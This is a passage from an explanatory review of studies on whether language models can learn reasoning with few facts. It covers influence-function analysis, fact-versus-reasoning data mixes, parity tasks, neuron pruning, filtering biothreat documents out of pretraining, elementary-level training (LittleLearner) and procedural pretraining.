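Here θ is the model's parameters, f is the log-probability of the answer, L is the model's loss on the document, and H is the curvature of the loss over the training data. The term −H⁻¹∇L estimates how the parameters would shift if the document counted for more in training. Combining it with ∇f gives the score, which is positive if that shift would make the answer more likely. The researchers approximated H with a refinement of K-FAC and considered only the MLP layers.

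The study used two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and a 2.5-billion-token sample of the pretraining data. The reasoning questions were simple mathematics, such as working out (7 − 4) × 7, finding the slope of a line through two points, or solving a linear equation. The factual questions were about things like the height of Mount Everest.

A document that helped with one slope question usually helped with other slope questions too, even though the numbers were different, while documents that helped with one factual question mostly had no effect on the others. We would expect this if the models learned a procedure from many documents but learned each fact from the few documents that state it.

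The researchers then searched for the answers in the 500 most influential documents. For the smaller model, they found the answers to 55% of the factual questions but to only two of the reasoning questions. For the larger model, they found 30% of the factual answers and none of the reasoning answers. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they did find a step of the calculation in documents from the sample that ranked below the top 500.

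The influential documents for reasoning often contained methods rather than answers. For each of the 20 slope questions put to the larger model, at least one of the top 100 documents explained how to calculate a slope, as a formula or as a computer program. Pages from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, appeared near the top of the reasoning rankings about ten times as often as they would have by chance. Code was also common among the documents that made the right answers less likely, so adding code to the training data would not necessarily help.

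The study's main weakness is its small sample of training documents. If the models learned to reason from a few rare documents, the sample would probably miss them, and the documents it did include would all seem to have little influence. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely, since the top-ranked documents were clearly relevant and the problems were of very common types. The study also covers only easy mathematics and does not cover what the models learned in post-training. And the scores estimate the effect of slightly changing one document's weight, which could be very different from the effect of leaving out every document about history.

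### Dividing training between facts and reasoning

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, changed the training data directly. Their artificial world works like 64 towns served by eight bus lines, where from each town, each line goes to one fixed destination. One kind of training example teaches a single fact, such as where line 3 goes from town 12. The other teaches reasoning by giving a starting town and a list of lines to take in order, then writing out every stop.

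The single-fact examples covered all 512 connections. The reasoning examples left some of them out, and the test used journeys that included at least one of these. A small transformer therefore had to use facts in a chain that it had only ever seen alone. Its training loss was

loss = β · (loss on single facts) + (1 − β) · (average loss per stop on journeys)

where β is the weight given to single facts. A mixture of the two kinds worked better than either kind alone. More surprisingly, longer journeys generally called for a larger share of single facts. A long worked example uses up more of a fixed budget, so the model has less left over for learning connections that the worked examples never mention. The researchers derived the same trend mathematically for a simplified model, and they also found that the best mixture depended on the difficulty and coverage of the reasoning data in two experiments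 with ordinary language.

This result shows that worked examples are an inefficient way to teach facts that a model must recall from its parameters. Every fact in this world was one that the test might require, so the result doesn't rule out a model that reasons well but knows few unrelated facts, such as those about the kings of England. A model that could read the bus timetable in its prompt would have less need for the single-fact examples.

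### Simple skills before combined ones

Goedecke worried that the examples from which a model learns a technique might be indispensable. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, found an extreme case in which a network could not learn a narrow skill from examples of that skill alone.

Their task uses strings of zeros and ones. The first few digits are control bits, which determine which of the remaining digits, the task bits, matter. The network must say whether the sum of the relevant task bits is odd (1) or even (0), a property called parity. In a tiny version with two control bits and four task bits, the first control bit selects the first two task bits and the second control bit selects the last two. If the task bits are 1 0 1 1, the possible questions are:

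| Control bits | Task bits that count | Sum | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 1 | 1, 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 1 | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 |

The first two rows are simple tasks and the last is a combined task. A network that can already do the simple tasks only needs to compute the parity of its two earlier answers to do the combined one. Here those answers are 1 and 0, so the combined answer is 1.

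Michaud and colleagues used four control bits and 64 task bits in their experiment. Each control bit selected four task bits, so the combined task depended on 16 task bits. They trained 40 small networks on the four simple tasks together with the combined one, and 27 of them learned the combined task within 2 billion examples, most in fewer than 200 million. They then trained 40 networks on the combined task alone, and none learned it within 2 billion examples.

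The reason is that even a network that has identified 15 of the 16 bits that determine parity can't do better than guessing, since the last bit can always reverse the answer. The simple tasks split the problem into parts that a network can learn separately. Networks with two hidden layers also learned faster than networks with one, probably because the first layer can compute the four simple answers and the second can combine them.

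Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and don't know whether real tasks behave this way to the same extent. They note that nobody has to train a self-driving car on a broad collection of text. The networks also depended on learning other skills, not facts. If real reasoning resembles this task, a developer who wants a model to do advanced algebra should keep elementary algebra in the training data but could leave out the founding dates of museums.

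*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (Nayak and Varshney, 2024) similarly assumes that a language model acquires an advanced skill once it has all of the skill's prerequisites and has learned at least one related concept from text. Under this assumption, a model needs some, but not all, of the concrete material for each skill. The paper is theoretical, and Nayak and Varshney did not test the assumption on a trained model.

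### Cutting a broad model down to one skill

If a model has to train broadly to learn a narrow skill, a developer could train it broadly and then delete everything except that skill. This would be easy if each skill had its own neurons. Michaud and colleagues tested this kind of deletion on networks that had learned two separate families of parity tasks, trying to keep the combined task from the first family and remove the one from the second.

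They scored each neuron by how much deleting it changed the loss on the task they wanted to keep:

score = |average loss with the neuron − average loss without it|

Then they deleted the neurons with the lowest scores. Performance on the wanted task fell quickly, but a little more training restored much of it. The same amount of training on the unwanted task often partly restored performance on that task too. The two skills were tangled together in some networks and fairly separate in others, depending on the network's width and the random numbers that training started from.

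Further training with a penalty on the weights, called the group lasso, worked much better:

loss = (loss on the wanted task) + λ · Σ √(sum of the squared weights of one neuron)

The sum runs over all neurons, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty pushes all of a neuron's weights towards zero together, so training concentrates the wanted skill in fewer neurons and clears out the rest. Michaud and colleagues could then delete more neurons without losing the wanted task, and could not recover the unwanted one.

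They had less success in isolating a skill in a real language model. They wanted a small model that was good at predicting Python code, and compared three ways of getting one:

- prune Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, and then train it further on Python
- train a new small model on the predictions of a larger Llama model (distillation)
- train a new small model on Python alone

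For a given size, pruning reached the same accuracy with much less new training data. That count leaves out the long pretraining Llama-3.2-1B had already been through, so the comparison favours pruning. The result is still useful to a developer who already has a general model.

However, once the model had trained further, deleting neurons at random worked about as well as deleting the ones that seemed to matter least for Python. The method had evidently not found a set of Python neurons to keep. The group lasso was also less efficient here than simply pruning and retraining. Michaud and colleagues tested the small models only on Python, so nobody knows how much other knowledge the models lost. They also measured how well the models predicted code, not whether the models could solve programming problems.

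### Leaving out one subject

Restricting the training data avoids having to separate skills from facts after training. The harm to the model depends on what the developer leaves out. Leaving out one subject removes only that subject's facts and methods. Leaving out most subjects removes most facts but also many methods. Leaving out only the rare facts in every subject would keep the methods, and is closest to what Karpathy proposed.

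In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the best test of leaving out one subject, though their goal was to publish models that could not help anyone misuse biology. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to biological threats. Their strictest filter discarded any document with at least two terms from a list, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. They trained the filtered models on slightly more of the remaining text to make up the difference.

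These models did far worse on questions about the removed subject. When they had to evaluate each possible answer without being shown the others, they did no better than chance. Yet O'Brien and colleagues found no drop in performance on the 53 MMLU topics outside the relevant parts of biology and medicine, or on tests of physical common sense, reading and everyday situations.

The knowledge was also very hard to add to the filtered models, even with 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. In Ghosal and colleagues' Harry Potter experiment, by comparison, knowledge returned within ten steps after standard unlearning. Standard unlearning seems to suppress knowledge without removing it, whereas a model trained on filtered data never learned it.

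The filtered models could still use the missing facts when given them in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the models did well when the prompt included the abstract. This is the desired behaviour for a cognitive core, although it is a weakness for a safety project. The test was easy, because the researchers designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract.

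This is good evidence that a developer can leave a subject out of the training data without making a model generally worse. It is weaker evidence about reasoning, because none of the general tests requires a long chain of steps and the models were not especially strong. The removed documents were also less than a tenth of the total, so a model could probably learn from other subjects whatever those documents taught about reasoning.

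### Training on elementary-school text

A much more drastic filter produced LittleLearner, a model that has read almost nothing above the level of a ten- or eleven-year-old. Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026), in *LittleLearner*, started from a large collection of educational web pages and narrowed it down in stages:

1. They discarded pages on which more than 5% of the words were ones that people usually learn after the age of 12.
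2. Two classifiers, trained on pages that a large model had graded, removed most of the remaining material above fifth grade.
3. A list of patterns caught advanced notation such as exponents, square roots and algebraic equations.
4. The final selection avoided pages with words that were much more common in advanced text.

Filtering left 88 billion tokens. When the researchers tested the filter on 460 passages of known grade level, it rejected every passage that was too advanced, but also about 65% of the elementary ones. They trained models with 0.6, 1.3 and 5 billion parameters on the filtered text and, for comparison, models of the same sizes on unfiltered pages.

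The largest LittleLearner could explain that gravity "pulls everything down", but it described Schrödinger's cat as a cat with two faces. It gave a wrong answer when it should have indicated that it didn't know, and many small models have the same problem on AA-Omniscience.

On elementary mathematics problems, the 5-billion-parameter model did about as well as its unfiltered counterpart, and the smallest model did better than its counterpart. The filtered models had seen far fewer facts from history, science and other subjects above a fifth-grade level. At this level of performance, a model does not need broad knowledge to reason as well as one that has it. But the level is low, since the 5-billion-parameter model solved only 34% of the problems even after some training on worked solutions.

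#### Trying to go beyond the curriculum

Li and colleagues then tried to get LittleLearner to solve problems from Grades 6 to 8. Making the model larger helped somewhat in Grades 6 and 7, where many problems resemble elementary arithmetic, but made essentially no difference in Grade 8.

Reinforcement learning improved elementary mathematics considerably and more advanced mathematics only slightly, whether the practice problems stayed within the elementary curriculum or went beyond it. The method may partly explain this, because reinforcement learning needs at least one success to start from. The researchers repeatedly selected problems that the model solved in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts, so any problem that it never solved would have dropped out of the practice set.

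Putting examples in the prompt worked no better. The table shows the percentage of problems the 5-billion-parameter model solved when its prompt included three examples of each problem type, written in different styles.

| Examples in the prompt | Elementary problems | Beyond elementary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0 | 6.0 |
| Solutions in full sentences | 36.8 | 5.9 |
| Solutions as bare equations | 17.0 | 1.6 |
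| Final answers only | 9.2 | 0.2 |

The model copied the style of the examples, so short examples led it to write short solutions, and it got more answers wrong. Written explanations of the method didn't help either.

To check whether LittleLearner could solve the harder problems but seldom did, the researchers allowed 1,024 attempts at each one. It still solved considerably fewer Grade 8 problems than the unfiltered model, although the paper gives its share as less than half in one place and about two-thirds in another. Both models had almost stopped improving after about 100 attempts, so more attempts would probably not have closed the gap.

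#### What the filter removed

Li and colleagues conclude that the pretraining data set the limit on what the model could do. The filter wasn't designed to separate facts from reasoning and removed a great deal of both, so this finding doesn't refute the idea of a model that reasons well and knows little.

One of the discarded pages poses a puzzle about 12 coins, one of which is counterfeit and weighs either more or less than the others. The solver has three weighings on a balance to find it and determine whether it is heavy or light. The puzzle requires almost no factual knowledge, but the filter removed it for being too difficult. The filter also removed nearly all algebra. A model that has never seen an equation with an unknown will struggle with Grade 8 mathematics, however much factual knowledge it has.

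A cleaner experiment would train a model on mathematics, puzzles and programming at every level and leave out most other subjects. If the model did as well on hard problems as one trained on unfiltered data, the missing facts would not have mattered. HRM-Text's training data partly fit this design, but it included rewritten Wikipedia articles, and nobody trained an otherwise identical model without them.

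LittleLearner also complicates the idea that skills depend on each other in a fixed order. It was better at dividing by two-digit numbers than by one-digit numbers, although children learn to divide by one-digit numbers first. Parity networks clearly benefit from learning simple tasks first, but it is harder to tell which skills are simple for a language model. A developer who chose training texts according to a school curriculum might therefore leave out the wrong material.

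### Leaving out rare facts in every subject

No one seems to have trained a model on text that covers every subject but leaves out the rare facts in each. This is hard partly because filters normally accept or reject whole documents, and a single page often contains both facts and reasoning. A lesson on slopes might use the height of a particular hill, and a history essay might argue carefully from obscure dates. Discarding such pages would lose the reasoning, so a developer would have to edit them, for example by having another model replace the names and dates.

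Some evidence suggests that a model could learn to reason without learning as many facts. Ruis and colleagues found that models draw on mostly different documents for facts and for mathematics. Co-LMLM comes closest to a direct test because its training skipped the facts inside ordinary sentences, but the model was too small to show whether it could have learned difficult reasoning. Merullo and colleagues' curvature edit removed mostly rare facts and spared logic, but the model had already learned from those facts.

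### Learning to reason before learning facts

Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go*, argue that models should learn to reason on artificial tasks before they learn language. (They later published the paper as *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*.) They worry that a model trained to predict text can succeed by using superficial patterns. For example, it might learn that an equals sign usually follows a plus sign and a number, without learning to add.

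Han and colleagues would instead use reinforcement learning from the very beginning. That is almost impossible in ordinary language, because a model with random parameters would hardly ever produce a correct answer to reward. With a vocabulary of 40,000 tokens, there are 1.6 billion possible two-token answers. They therefore suggest starting with logic games and similar tasks that use only a few symbols, and gradually adding more. The model would work with a short context window and learn to read facts from an external memory and write new ones to it.

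Han and colleagues take their inspiration from the game of Go, where DeepMind's AlphaGo first imitated human players and then improved through reinforcement learning. Its successor, AlphaZero, learned without human games and became stronger. Han and colleagues repeated the comparison on a small 9 × 9 board. The agent that learned from scratch won every game against one that only imitated experts. It also won 66% of games against an agent that imitated first and then used reinforcement learning, and 92% when that agent had to stay closer to its original style of play.

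Developers often impose a restriction similar to that last condition on language models, to stop them from producing nonsense that happens to earn a high reward. Han and colleagues accept that without the condition, and with unlimited training, both agents could end up equally good. So the experiment may be better evidence about the restriction than about learning from human games. Go also has simple rules and a clear winner, unlike most uses of language.

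Their experiment with a language model tests the proposal less directly, because the model had already learned language. They asked a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters which of several vectors was at right angles to a given one. It answered 89% of new questions correctly before any further training, and 93% after reinforcement learning. When the model first trained on a set of questions with their correct answers, and then with reinforcement learning, it scored 80% on new questions, even though it got every training question right. The training answers came without any working, and the model learned to skip the working too. This is a good reason to train on full solutions, but it doesn't show that a model should learn to reason before it learns language.

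The researchers also raise objections to their own proposal. Reinforcement learning from scratch could be too expensive for large models, and artificial tasks might not teach the kinds of reasoning that people need in ordinary language. The boundary between knowledge and reasoning can also be unclear. For example, someone who pours very hot coffee into a porcelain cup rather than a metal one may be reasoning about heat or just doing what people usually do.

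#### Practice on abstract data

*Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) tested starting with abstract tasks, but without reinforcement learning. The models first learned to predict the output of simple programs that sort a list, remove its duplicates or merge two lists. This data contains no facts about the world. The models then went through standard pretraining on text, code or mathematics.

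A very small amount of practice made later training much more efficient. The table shows how much of the ordinary data a model needed after this practice to predict text as well as a model trained on all of it.

| Ordinary data | Abstract tokens first | Ordinary data needed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 2.1 million | 55 |
| Code with comments | 2.1 million | 67 |
| Mathematics questions | 10.4 million | 86 |

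Small models trained on shuffled versions of the abstract sequences did no better on test tasks than models without any abstract training, so the benefit came from the rules behind the sequences and not from the symbols. Part of the benefit lasted through later training. A model with 124 million parameters solved a few short programming problems after abstract training, while the same model without it solved none in up to 80 attempts.

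This supports the claim that models can learn something useful for language before they learn any facts. But Jiang and colleagues mostly measured how well models predict text, and their largest model had 1.3 billion parameters. All the models were also later trained on ordinary text that included facts. The earlier training reduced how much of that text they needed, but every model still needed hundreds of millions of tokens.

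To find where the benefit was stored, the researchers kept only some of the layers from the abstract stage and reset the others to random values. The attention layers carried most of the benefit for pure code, while the MLP layers carried most of it for ordinary language. The MLP result is harder to explain if the main job of those layers is to store facts, because the abstract data contained none. MLP layers must also learn some general processing that helps with language.

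*Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) found that different abstract tasks improve different skills, and Jiang and colleagues later saw the same pattern. Training on balanced brackets raised a small model's accuracy at finding an item in a long list from about 10% to 98%, while a different task helped most with addition. They then combined the attention layers of a model trained on one abstract task with the MLP layers of a model trained on another. After further training on each of four test tasks, the combined model averaged 89.3%, compared with 80.6% for the best model trained on only one abstract task and 57.4% for a model trained on none. A curriculum that taught reasoning first would therefore probably need many kinds of abstract task, and no one yet knows which ones would prepare a model for a mathematical proof.
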